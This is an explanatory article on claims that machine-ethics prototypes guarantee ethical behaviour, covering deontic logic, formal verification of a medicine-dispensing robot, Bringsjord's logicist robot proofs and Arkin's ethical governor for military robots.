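# Guarantees of ethical behaviour in machine ethics: what was claimed, how it was tested and what became of it

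## What does it mean to guarantee that a machine behaves ethically?

Researchers in machine ethics try to build machines whose own decisions take ethical considerations into account. Computer ethics, by contrast, deals with how people ought to use computers. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, in their edited collection *Machine Ethics*, likewise distinguish developing ethics for machines from developing ethics for the people who use them. Since about 2005, researchers in machine ethics have written programs and built robots to show that the idea can work, and some have said that their methods ensure, verify or guarantee ethical behaviour. A guarantee is a statement that a property holds in every case its stated premises cover, so its worth depends on the premises as much as on the proof.

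The field took shape in 2005 and 2006. In November 2005 AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held a symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia, as one of its eight autumn symposia. The Andersons and Chris Armen chaired it. The papers AAAI published from the meeting cover topics including Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, a mobile robot with a utilitarian design, and deontic logic, which has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Bill Hibbard, whose own paper the organisers had turned down, complained in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that all the papers on implementation relied on logic except one, which used a neural network that learned from examples. Hibbard had a grievance, and the published papers also include one on what statistics could do for ethics, but the papers did lean towards logic. This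 probably helps to explain why talk of proof came so easily to the field.

Allen, Wallach and Smit made the practical case for machine ethics in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), published that summer in a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* on the subject. They started from the driverless trains that already ran in several cities. Because separate companies and teams build the parts of a large system, there may be nobody who fully understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. Designers therefore cannot settle every ethical question beforehand, and the machine has to assess whether its own options are acceptable. Allen and colleagues set aside the question of whether a machine could be genuinely moral. They saw the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents. If that turned out to have clear limits, they thought people should stop relying on autonomous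 systems and make more of the decisions themselves.

Other advocates added that a machine with explicit principles could cite them to justify a choice and apply them in situations its designers had not foreseen. In their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) report another motive, the hope that programming an ethical theory would help people understand it better. Some authors would not let a machine act by itself wherever people disagree about the right course, but Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that declining to act is also a moral choice.

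### Kinds of ethical machine

The vocabulary for this question comes largely from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. He set out four kinds of ethical agent in 2006 and explained them to general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
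- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. Moor's examples are the cash machine that pays out the right amount and the cockpit device that warns pilots when the ground is near.
- An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about a situation and works out what to do, including when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent has consciousness, intentionality and free will as well. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

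Moor thought that builders should aim for explicit agents, since full agents were too much to hope for and implicit ones were not enough. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent. The scheme has lasted anyway, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act. The step from implicit to explicit agents matters a good deal for guarantees, because the maker of an explicit agent seems to be vouching for its moral judgement. A bank, by contrast, can vouch for the payouts of its cash machines without anyone mistaking this for a claim about ethics.

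There are two main ways to give such an agent its ethics. In the top-down approach, people write the rules in advance. Examples include a 2006 proposal to control robots through deontic logic, and the ethical governor, a component that checks a military robot's proposed actions and blocks or changes any that break its rules. In the bottom-up approach, a program learns from cases, such as pairs of actions in which people have marked the better one. Hybrids start from given rules and modify them.

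Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, compare written rules with learning. Written rules suit limited domains where designers can predict the context, and engineers can examine them before the machine goes into use. Charisi and colleagues doubt that learning spares designers the choice of a moral theory, because somebody still has to decide which features of a case the program will take into account. A program that receives only the consequences of actions, and not the motives, already has most of a moral theory built in. It is also hard to certify that a learned system meets any particular requirement.

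The best-known top-down code is Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from fiction, though several builders of real prototypes have borrowed from them. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by failing to act, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. The laws seem less reasonable when applied thoroughly. Moor points out that the First Law might oblige a robot to roam the world preventing harm, or to obstruct its owner's plans because nearly all plans carry some risk.

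### Obligation, permission and prohibition

To reason with rules like these a program needs them in a formal language. Deontic logic supplies one, and its basic vocabulary is small. Take a robot that hands out painkillers to a patient at home, and let *p* stand for "the robot gives the patient a tablet". Write O(*p*) for "*p* is obligatory", P(*p*) for "*p* is permitted", F(*p*) for "*p* is forbidden", and ¬ for "not". Any one of the three operators is enough to define the other two:

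| Taking as basic | Obligatory | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | O(*p*) | ¬O(¬*p*) | O(¬*p*) |
| Permission | ¬P(¬*p*) | P(*p*) | ¬P(*p*) |
| Prohibition | F(¬*p*) | ¬F(*p*) | F(*p*) |

The robot may give the tablet if and only if it has no obligation to withhold it.

The operators for obligation and permission in deontic logic resemble those for necessity and possibility. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) notes that agents can violate their obligations, so *p* does not follow from O(*p*), "*p* is obligatory", as it would from "*p* is necessary". A correct deduction that the robot ought to withhold the tablet is therefore no evidence that it will. A separate mechanism has to make the dispenser act on that conclusion.

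The standard system also assumes that obligations never conflict, so if *p* is obligatory, ¬*p* is not. Suppose the code obliges the robot to relieve severe pain and also never to give a fifth tablet in a day, and one evening only a fifth tablet would help. If *p* stands for "the robot gives a fifth tablet", the code now implies both O(*p*) and O(¬*p*), which contradicts the assumption. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that the robot may do anything. Anyone who writes a code in this logic has to show that its rules cannot conflict or add a way of ranking them.

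### Verifying and validating a medicine robot

Engineers had methods for checking machines against requirements long before anyone applied them to ethics. These methods start from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Engineers verify a system by checking whether it meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether the specification matches what people want and whether the model of the world behind it is accurate. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* gives the computer scientist Barry Boehm's version, in which the verifier asks "Am I building the product right?" and the validator asks "Am I building the right product?"

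*System Verification And Validation*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, counts inspection, analysis, demonstration and test among the methods of verification, so a robot may be called "verified" after passing some trials, without any proof. Formal verification is stricter, because it shows by mathematical proof or exhaustive checking that a system, or a model of it, meets a specification. In model checking, a common type of formal verification, a program searches every state that a finite model can reach.

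Suppose the patient's doctor allows four tablets a day. The robot's program keeps a count, *n*, of the tablets it has given since midnight. When the patient asks for a tablet and *n* is less than 4, the program releases one and adds 1 to *n*; otherwise it refuses. At midnight the program resets *n* to 0. The specification is that *n* never exceeds 4.

A model checker starts at *n* = 0 and tries each event that can happen there. A request leads to 1, and midnight leads back to 0. The checker does the same from 1, 2 and 3. At 4, a request changes nothing and midnight again leads to 0, so there are no new states to try and the search ends. It has found five states, none above the limit. The result covers every possible sequence of requests, however long, which no number of trial runs could do. If the programmer had written "at most 4" instead of "less than 4", the checker would have reached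 *n* = 5 and reported the path that led there, five requests with no midnight in between. Model checking is best at finding slips of this kind.

The correct program still has a serious fault. A patient can take four tablets shortly before midnight and four more shortly after, making eight within an hour, while *n* never exceeds 4. The verification is sound, but it checked the program against a wrong specification, since the doctor meant at most four tablets in any 24-hour period. Only validation could have caught this, by comparing the written rule with what the doctor intended.

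### The premises behind a guarantee

Even with the specification corrected, the proof is about a count in a model, not about the real patient. A guarantee that applies to the patient needs six premises, and the medicine robot shows how each of them could fail.

| Premise | A failure in the medicine robot |
|---|---|
| The ethical code is the right one | The code limits the dose but has no rule for a patient who refuses the drug |
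| The specification translates the code correctly | "Four a day" becomes "four since midnight" |
| The sensors deliver true facts | Two tablets stick together and the counter registers one |
| The world model is sound | A relative gives the patient the same drug from a cupboard, which the model leaves out |
| The reasoning is correct | The program tests for "at most 4" in place of "less than 4" |
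| The hardware does what the program tells it | The dispenser's gate jams open |

Formal verification covers the reasoning and takes the rest as given. Someone can extend the model to include, say, a faulty counter, but the proof then needs a premise about how counters fail. Proof is still useful despite these limits, because a good proof makes its assumptions explicit and an engineer can then test them one at a time.

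The medicine robot is an easy case because a dose limit is already nearly a specification, which most moral rules are not. Allen and colleagues contrast obeying posted speed limits with never causing harm to a human being, and note that engineers build well for well-specified tasks but "there's no clear task specification for moral behavior". Designers must also decide whether a rule is a hard constraint, which the machine may never break, or a soft one, which can give way to other goals. Charisi and colleagues add that a general guideline has to be reduced before a program can use it, preferably to one clear interpretation, and that there are many ways to turn a continuous sensor reading into a yes-or-no proposition for the program to reason about. Each of these choices can lose part of the original rule.

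The world model poses a different problem, because the machine keeps using it after its designers have finished. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a gap between the designers' world model and the real world, which later design steps have to address. In one of its examples, a system that picks the best strategy according to its own beliefs does worse than one that follows fixed rules. But fixed rules may not cover an unforeseen event. Allen and colleagues thought the constraint-based approach would probably produce "bounded morality", meaning inoffensive behaviour as long as every situation fits what the designers predicted. On hardware, Charisi and colleagues expect any real-world system to malfunction in some situation sooner or later.

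### Four strengths of claim

A "guarantee" can mean very different things, depending on how many of these premises it requires. The strongest guarantee, that the machine always acts ethically, requires all six. One of them is that the ethical code is the right one, and no computation can establish that while people disagree about morality as much as they do.

A builder might claim only that the machine always obeys a given code. If the code sets a limit of four tablets, the doctor is responsible for choosing that limit and the builder for making sure the machine keeps to it. This division of labour is reasonable and common in engineering. But the claim still depends on what physically happens, so it is false if two tablets stick together and the patient gets a fifth.

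A narrower claim again is that the machine never chooses what it believes to be worse. Louise Dennis and colleagues argued in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) that the most crucial thing to verify about a system's choices is that its controlling program never deliberately makes one it believes to be unsafe. "Belief" here is a technical term for what the program has stored as true. The usual safety property is □¬bad: at every moment, nothing bad is the case. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad: at every moment, the program believes that nothing bad is the case. (They gloss this as the program never believing that something bad happens, which is slightly weaker, since a program with no belief either way would satisfy the gloss and fail the formula.)

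Engineers can check this property over a finite set of choices without modelling the outside world, but the check then ignores the stuck tablets. The robot gives a fifth tablet while its count stands at four, and the property still holds. Dennis and colleagues state that they do not verify real-world outcomes and that they assume a separate analysis of the control system has supplied theorems about what actions lead to. The property still matters, because people often judge each other by what they knew at the time, and a robot that failed even this test would be alarming.

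Last, a builder may report that the machine did well in tests. This is no guarantee, because tests cover only the cases somebody tried. But a test on a physical robot shows how its sensors, motors and surroundings interact, and it can expose a false premise in a proof. Moor preferred this kind of evidence. Moor thought that ethical competence is not usually all or nothing, and that a robot can be assessed much as a person is, by comparing its decisions with those of humans or by asking it for justifications and judging how good they are.

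These claims are easily confused. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) uses the term "language of certainty" for words such as "guarantee", "ensure" and "prove" in writing on the dangers of general AI, and criticises this literature for often failing to separate an agent's intentions from its actions and their consequences. A proof about an agent's beliefs concerns something like its intentions, while the public mostly cares about consequences. A reader who sees "verified" in a headline cannot tell which of them the proof was about, even if the builders made this clear in their own paper. For any prototype, then, one has to ask what its builders claimed, which premises the claim rested on, what evidence they offered, and what became of the work.

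## What did the deontic-logic robots prove?

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that a robot should perform only those actions that software can prove permissible in a deontic logic that people have selected. They worked at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, with funding from the US Air Force's research laboratory. They were answering Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had predicted that AI would inevitably produce powerful robots that behave immorally. Bringsjord and colleagues thought engineers could prevent this. They asked how to ensure that robots in hospitals and on battlefields "always behave in an ethically correct manner", and how people could know in advance that they would.

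The authors offered robots that would obey a given ethical code, which is narrower than a promise about ethics in general. They expressed no preference among ethical theories, and a hospital could combine them, with utilitarian rules for doses of painkillers and strict duties for mercy killing. Whatever the code, the robots would have to take only permissible actions and perform every relevant obligatory action, apart from ties and conflicts. The stated objective was to maximise the probability of certifiably ethical behaviour, which is weaker than guaranteeing it.

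Bringsjord made a stronger claim in a talk that year. His slides, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (Bringsjord, 2006), end with the line "Logic is our only hope, ladies and gentlemen." In the paper, he and his co-authors wrote only that they could not see another approach succeeding, though one might still exist.

### From a code to a proof

The method runs as follows.

1. Human overseers choose an ethical code. It includes specific rules for the setting, such as which medical procedures are permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.
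2. Engineers translate the code into the formulas of a logic with an exact grammar and exact rules of inference.
3. They add an ontology, which is a vocabulary for what the code takes for granted (time, events, actions, agents), together with general truths. One such truth is that if Wednesday is later than Tuesday and Tuesday later than Monday, then Wednesday is later than Monday.
4. They add facts about the place where the robot will work, for instance the hospital's floor plan.
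5. They program the rules of inference, so that a theorem prover can search for a proof that an action is permissible and a model finder can search for a situation that refutes it.
6. They give the overseers an interactive system for questioning these tools. If the software cannot reach a verdict, the robots suspend the action while people work one out.

The authors wanted the overseers to be able to read the proofs. Many theorem provers use a technique called resolution, whose output almost nobody can follow, so the authors chose natural deduction, which resembles the way mathematicians argue. They also wanted each proof to come with an explanation in English.

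The authors argued for logic partly because ethicists already state theories in sentences and argue from them, and partly because logic had succeeded in computer science. The argument most relevant here was that proof is more trustworthy than testing, since a program that passes every trial may still fail the next, while a valid argument from true premises cannot reach a false conclusion. If a robot had the power to end a patient's life, they thought it reckless to deploy it without a proof that it would not do so wrongly.

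They were right about the limits of testing, but the premises of a proof still need testing. Testing a premise such as "the pump delivers the dose that the program orders" requires observing many pumps.

### Two robots in intensive care

The authors set their example in the year 2020, in a hospital where teams of robots and software agents deliver much of the care. Two robots, R1 and R2, work overnight in the intensive care unit. R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should come off it gradually as her strength returns. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, which only a very costly drug controls. Each robot can do one harmful thing:

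- *term*: R1 ends H1's life support without human authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise soon die;
- *delay*: R2 holds back H2's pain drug, to save money for a hospital that is short of it.

Standard deontic logic can express that something ought to be the case, but not who ought to bring it about. The authors therefore used a logic that the philosopher John Horty had devised for agents and their actions. Write Ought(R1, *p*) for "R1 ought to see to it that *p*" and Does(R1, *p*) for "R1 sees to it that *p*". The authors then ranked the four possible outcomes, with "+!!" for the best and "−!!" for the worst:

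| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | +!! | − |
| R1 ends life support | −! | −!! |

The four candidate codes are J, a harsh utilitarian code for R1; J*, which extends J to R2; O, a code for R2 that is closer to common sense; and O*, which extends O to R1. For each code, the researchers used the prover to check whether the best outcome follows.

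| Code | What it requires | Outcomes left open if the robots obey | Does +!! follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Ought(R1, *term*) | −! or −!! | No |
| J* | J, and Ought(R2, *delay*) | −!! | No |
| O | Ought(R2, ¬*delay*) | +!! or −! | No |
| O* | O, and Ought(R1, ¬*term*) | +!! | Yes |

The proof for O* is short. If O* is in force, so is O, and therefore R2 ought not to delay the drug. O* adds that R1 ought not to end life support. If both robots do as they ought, then Does(R2, ¬*delay*) and Does(R1, ¬*term*) hold, and the ranking makes this combination the best outcome. Code O fails only because it does not cover R1, so the prover cannot rule out *term*. The authors concluded that with O* in force, "neither robot can perform a misdeed".

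The conclusion depends almost entirely on two premises, both supplied by people. One is the ranking of outcomes. The table uses symbols instead of numbers to avoid suggesting that anyone must measure outcomes in a utilitarian way, but somebody still has to put them in order. The five people waiting for organs do not appear in the table. An overseer who cared most about them and about the hospital's budget could rank the bottom right-hand cell first, and the same reasoning would then select J*, with the prover working just as well as before.

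The other premise is that the robots obey. Bringsjord and colleagues called it "the natural and key assumption" that robots meet all their stringent obligations. An obligation is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that *p*. In symbols:

Ought(R, Ought(R, *p*)) → Does(R, *p*)

The four codes as written contain only plain obligations, so the authors also had to assume for the proof that these obligations are stringent. Without this premise, O* implies only that the robots ought to behave well.

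Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, independently rebuilt the example in standard deontic logic and ran it on Hyper, a theorem prover from another group. They too found that only O* guarantees the best outcome. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015) gave the running time as 2.6 seconds, and about the same for a second program, Pellet. Their version has no premise about obedience. They used the prover to show that O* is incompatible with any permissible situation in which the best outcome does not occur. So they proved that, under O*, the best outcome occurs wherever everyone's duties are fulfilled, but they did not prove that the robots will fulfil them.

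The example was meant to be simple, and the authors noted that a real code would classify every basic action a hospital robot can take. It demonstrates that a computer can check the consequences of a code. It also shows why such checks are useful, since a busy committee might well approve O without noticing that it leaves R1 free to end life support. But the best outcome is defined as the one in which neither robot takes its bad action, and O* forbids exactly those two actions. The proof does not cover the difficult parts of the problem, such as recognising that a certain movement of a robot's arm amounts to ending life support.

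Bringsjord and colleagues wrote in the journal version that they had "successfully implemented and demonstrated this approach". They were referring to software that encodes the logic and checks such proofs, and the demonstration did not involve a robot.

### The surgeon who does not operate

Bringsjord and colleagues conceded three limits. The hardest arises because humans will work beside the robots and will sometimes fail in their duties. The two conditions for the robots describe a world without wrongdoing and include nothing about what to do once somebody has done wrong. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm had shown in 1963 how much difficulty deontic logic has with duties that arise from wrongdoing, and they adapted his puzzle to a hospital setting.

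Standard deontic logic has three kinds of axiom. With O(*p*) again for "*p* is obligatory", they are:

- every tautology of ordinary propositional logic;
- O(*p* → *q*) → (O(*p*) → O(*q*));
- O(*p*) → ¬O(¬*p*), so that obligations never conflict.

The logic has two rules of inference. The first lets us infer *q* from *p* and *p* → *q*. The second lets us infer O(*p*) from a proof of *p*. This rule applies only to what the logic can prove, so the fact that Jones lied does not imply that Jones ought to have lied.

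Now let *s* stand for "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and *t* for "Jones tells the patient that the surgery will happen". Four statements describe the case:

1. O(*s*): Jones ought to operate.
2. O(*s* → *t*): it ought to be that if Jones operates, Jones tells the patient.
3. ¬*s* → O(¬*t*): if Jones does not operate, Jones ought not to tell the patient so.
4. ¬*s*: Jones does not operate.

The authors were willing to bet that this has happened in real hospitals. But the second axiom turns statement 2 into O(*s*) → O(*t*), and with statement 1 this gives O(*t*), meaning that Jones ought to tell the patient. Statements 3 and 4 give O(¬*t*), meaning that Jones ought not to. The third axiom rules out having both, so the description is contradictory, and a robot that reasoned from it could prove that any action is permissible.

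Rewriting the statements does not help much. If statement 2 becomes *s* → O(*t*), "if Jones operates, Jones ought to tell", the contradiction disappears, but the new statement follows from the fact that Jones does not operate, because a conditional with a false first half counts as true. If statement 3 instead becomes O(¬*s* → ¬*t*), it follows from statement 1 alone. So would the opposite instruction, O(¬*s* → *t*), so the new statement gives no guidance. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) sets out all four ways of combining these readings for a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, and reports that each version is either inconsistent or contains a redundant statement.

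Furbach and colleagues examined a variant about theft and punishment and preferred a version that is at least consistent, though one of its rules is redundant. Once somebody has stolen, this version implies both that they ought not to steal and that they ought to be punished so, oddly, in the ideal world the person is innocent but is punished anyway.

Logicians have responded by changing the logic, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* notes that they have suggested many different solutions. *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning (extended version)* (2022) calls the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer, because the system is vulnerable to many well-known paradoxes, and reports that people who reason formally about norms now usually use other deontic logics. The main alternatives are these:

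- Dyadic deontic logics have a two-place operator, O(*t* | *s*), for "*t* is obligatory given *s*". One family, which *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) traces to Bengt Hansson and David Lewis, ranks possible situations from better to worse. Roughly, O(*t* | *s*) is true if *t* holds in the best situations in which *s* holds. In the best situations overall, Jones operates and tells the patient. In the best of those where Jones does not operate, Jones keeps quiet. The two duties apply to different sets of situations and do not collide.
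- Defeasible logics let an exception override a general rule. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) belongs here, and it requires conclusions about duties to be consistent with the known facts.
- Norm-based logics keep the norms apart from statements of fact.
- *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) treats norms as constraints in a logic program, and a constraint can give way in some circumstances. Its survey of earlier solutions also includes logics that track how obligations change over time.

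The problem matters beyond philosophy because the European Union's data protection regulation contains a structure of the same kind. These logics let a programmer write down a duty that applies after a failure without breaking the whole system, but they do not supply the duty. Someone must already have decided, for example, what the medicine robot should do if a nurse forgets to record a dose.

### Speed, missing codes and false inputs

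The second limit the authors conceded was speed. Proofs take longer to find in more expressive logics, and the authors expected to translate theirs into first-order logic, for which no procedure can settle every question. They estimated that the ethical code, ontology and local facts would total no more than four million formulas, and noted that existing systems could reason over that many quickly enough. They did not test this with an ethical code.

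The hospital example also needed little expressive power, since it names only two robots and two actions. The authors quoted Asimov's three laws as a simple code but did not formalise them, because even the First Law needs a stronger logic. That law has to cover every robot, every human and every state of affairs that would injure that human.

The third limit, which the authors acknowledged, was that the method would not work for every robot in every environment. It requires an ethical code, which people may be unable to formulate for some domains. The authors recommended that nobody deploy robots in life-or-death situations where the relevant experts cannot express the governing principles in clear English. This restriction was sensible, and stricter than much of what later advocates of autonomous machines have accepted.

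They did not list false inputs among the threats. Briggs, at Tufts University, took up that problem in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, objecting that deontic-logic systems and the ethical governor both assume the robot already has the morally relevant facts. In the paper's thought experiment, a robot's only ethical rule is never to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to the operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down somebody else's red tower. But when the operator tells it to turn towards the tower and go straight, it obeys and knocks the tower over, because nobody gave it the rule that going straight would do so.

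Briggs adds that rule, and the operator lies instead, saying that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. A robot that trusts its own sensors is deceived by another lie, that the owner has given the tower away. A robot that stops believing anyone who gives a forbidden order becomes useless as soon as an honest user mixes up two towers. The story is invented, but the ethical reasoning is perfect in every version, so it is hard to see how a better deontic logic would help.

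### Putting the logic on robots

In 2014 the US Navy's Office of Naval Research funded a larger project, which Matthias Scheutz of Tufts led with partners at Brown University and Rensselaer. Bello, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, was the Navy's programme officer. Rensselaer illustrated the aim with a robot medic carrying urgent medicine to a field hospital. On the way it meets a Marine with a broken thigh bone. It has to decide whether to stop, and then whether it is allowed to cause severe pain by applying traction that could prevent fatal bleeding.

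Bringsjord planned for every decision to pass a very quick check in a simple logic, which would trigger slower and deeper reasoning when needed. The stated reason was that "no finite ruleset created ahead of time by humans can anticipate every possible scenario" in war. This was a change from 2006, when the question was how people could know in advance what a robot would do. In an unforeseen situation, a robot may well prove its verdict from an approved code, but no overseer will have seen the proof beforehand.

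Some of this work reached physical machines. One paper from the project, reproduced in Bringsjord and Giancola's lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (2019), deals with akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. It defines akrasia by eight conditions, chiefly that the agent believes it ought to do one thing, wants to do another that excludes it, and does what it wants. The researchers demonstrated the model on two real robots that faced a temptation to break the principles of just war. They also designed a four-layer stack of ethical reasoning to connect with the Tufts group's robot software. The Rensselaer AI and Reasoning Laboratory (RAIR Lab) also has a video of its robots' moral reasoning, and it built two theorem provers and a program that turns some English sentences into formulas. Demonstrations like these show that the parts can work together, but they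 give little idea of how often they would fail.

The group also tried to ensure that robots would obey, as its argument assumed. If the ethical reasoner is one module among many, another module can act without consulting it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argued in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* that control from outside the operating system would be "at best dangerously brittle". Placing the check in the operating system would make it much harder for other software to bypass, though a jammed motor could still prevent the robot from obeying.

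### Double effect on the trolley track

The group's most detailed later work automates a principle that many people seem to use. The doctrine of double effect says when an agent may do something that has both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, require that:

- the action is not forbidden in itself;
- its net benefit exceeds a chosen threshold;
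- the agent intends good effects and none of the bad ones;
- the bad effects are not the means to the good ones.

They also gave a condition that the agent would rather not have to act at all, but left it out of the formal version because reasoning about what might have been is too hard to compute. Their logic has operators for knowledge, belief and intention. Its obligation operator is dyadic, which they say blocks the standard contradictions.

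They tested the system on two simulated trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can push a person in front of it, which stops the trolley and kills that person. Each death counts as −1 and the threshold is 0.5, so saving two people and killing one is enough of a benefit in either case. The cases differ on the condition about means, which the program tests by deleting every formula that mentions the victim and checking whether the other two still survive. In the side-track case they do, so the death is a side effect. In the other case, nothing stops the trolley without the person to push, so that death is a means and the program rejects the push.

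The two problems required 39 and 38 formulas. Each simulation took about a second or less, and checking the conditions took roughly another second in total. The program gives the verdicts that the doctrine implies and that most people share. But the test is very small. The 2006 estimate for a working domain was up to four million formulas, about a hundred thousand times as many.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledged that they had supplied the utilities and the duty to save the two people, and that the system could not handle uncertainty. Most importantly, the doctrine depends on intentions. They imagined two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a human, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. The cars behave identically, but the one that likes killing dogs violates the doctrine. A verifier therefore needs access to the system's intentions, and the authors concluded that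 a complete black box would be impossible to verify. Asking such a system what it intends would mean relying on its honesty.

### Guns, drones and conflicting reports

By 2021 the group was proposing much more ambitious uses. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) suggested using AI to guard guns and lock them when firing would be unethical. They presented this as a "blue-sky" idea and supported it with two simulations that they called "confessedly simple".

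In one simulation, a man intends to shoot innocent people. The program proves that this is forbidden, because killing would prevent the victims from pursuing any of their goals, and it finds no exception under the doctrine of double effect, so the gun locks. In the other, the police intend to shoot the attacker, which would save four officers, and the program proves that their guns must stay usable. The first proof took less than a second on an Apple laptop, and the second took three seconds.

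The programmers had to state in formulas who was about to attack whom, and why. A real device would have to find this out for itself, and the authors list the human's intentions among the things a guarding AI must be able to know. They also considered the objection that manufacturers might leave the AI out of their guns, and replied that AI elsewhere could watch for the weapons, for example across a city full of sensors. This answers the objection but requires a surveillance system that would itself need a good deal of ethical scrutiny. Their proofs show that the verdict follows from the description of the scene. The simulations do not test whether a device could get that description right in a crowded car park, which is by far the harder task.

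A companion paper, *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), does address unreliable information. In its scenario, a NATO squad must decide whether to destroy a former hospital where terrorists may be preparing an attack and civilians may also be present. Drones at high and low altitude and a radar that sees through walls send conflicting reports. An adjudicating program weighs these reports and gives people a recommendation based on the doctrine of double effect.

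Part of the weighing resembles a vote: other things being equal, the program treats a statement as more reasonable if it believes that more of the other agents believe that statement. This helps when one sensor is faulty, but several sensors with the same fault could outvote a good one. The high-altitude drone in the scenario shows another risk. It detects nobody and, because it believes that it is state of the art at such scans, validly deduces that the building is empty. If the drone has missed people inside, they could die because of that deduction.

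The same paper contains the programme's strongest claim, that people can build a machine and show it to be "formally verified to always act in accordance with an ethical theory". It describes four steps: choose an ethical theory, automate the proofs, build the reasoning into the robot's operating system and install that system in a physical robot. Since "act" refers to what the robot physically does, the claim requires true inputs and working hardware as well as sound reasoning. The paper's evidence is a worked scenario, which supports only the narrower claim that the program can derive and justify a recommendation, given certain reports and a certain principle.

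### The hospital of 2020

The RAIR Lab continued this work for years, publishing papers on ethical operating systems in 2018, virtuous machines in 2019 and ethical decisions under uncertainty in 2020 and 2022. Other researchers can obtain its provers, which is not true of many prototypes in machine ethics. But the hospital, gun and drone cases are formal examples or simulations, and the physical robots appear in laboratory demonstrations. None of the group's papers discussed above reports using such a logic to control a robot working in a hospital or on a battlefield.

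Bringsjord and colleagues imagined a hospital in 2020 where robots gave injections, performed surgery and watched over intensive care patients at night. In 2020, doctors and nurses still ran intensive care, and surgeons controlled the surgical robots. No one had built the robots that were supposed to need an ethical code for ending life support, and the Rensselaer group was still working on how a machine should reason about ethics when it is unsure of the facts.

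## What did the ethical governor for military robots deliver?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied the idea of checking a robot's actions against a written code to armed robots. The US Army Research Office funded the project from 2006 to 2009. As Arkin explained in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), roboticists call a weapon autonomous if, once people have given it a task, it can select and attack a target without further human intervention. The term does not imply free will. Arkin expected armies to deploy such weapons eventually, and he wanted the weapons to obey the laws of war, such as the Geneva Conventions, and the rules of engagement, which tell a force when it may fire.

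### An aim and a hypothesis

In *Governing lethal behavior*, Arkin (2008) presents what sounds like a guarantee as the project's aim, not its result. The research "is intended to ensure that robots do not behave illegally or unethically" in battle, but the same summary calls the system only "potentially suitable" for keeping a robot within the law.

Arkin also told the *New York Times* in 2008 that his "research hypothesis" was that robots could one day behave better in battle than human soldiers do. The publisher of his book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), reprints the remark in its description. He sounded surer by 2010, when he wrote in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that he was "convinced" robots could do better than soldiers, though he did not believe a robot could be perfectly ethical in battle.

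The aim and the hypothesis need different evidence. Ensuring lawful conduct means ruling out every unlawful attack, whereas a robot could behave better than soldiers and still commit war crimes, as long as it committed fewer. Showing that robots behave better would require measuring how robots and soldiers act in comparable situations, and no proof about a rule checker could replace those measurements.

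Arkin's figures for soldiers came largely from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, which meant unnecessarily damaging their property or hitting or kicking them. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Some 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

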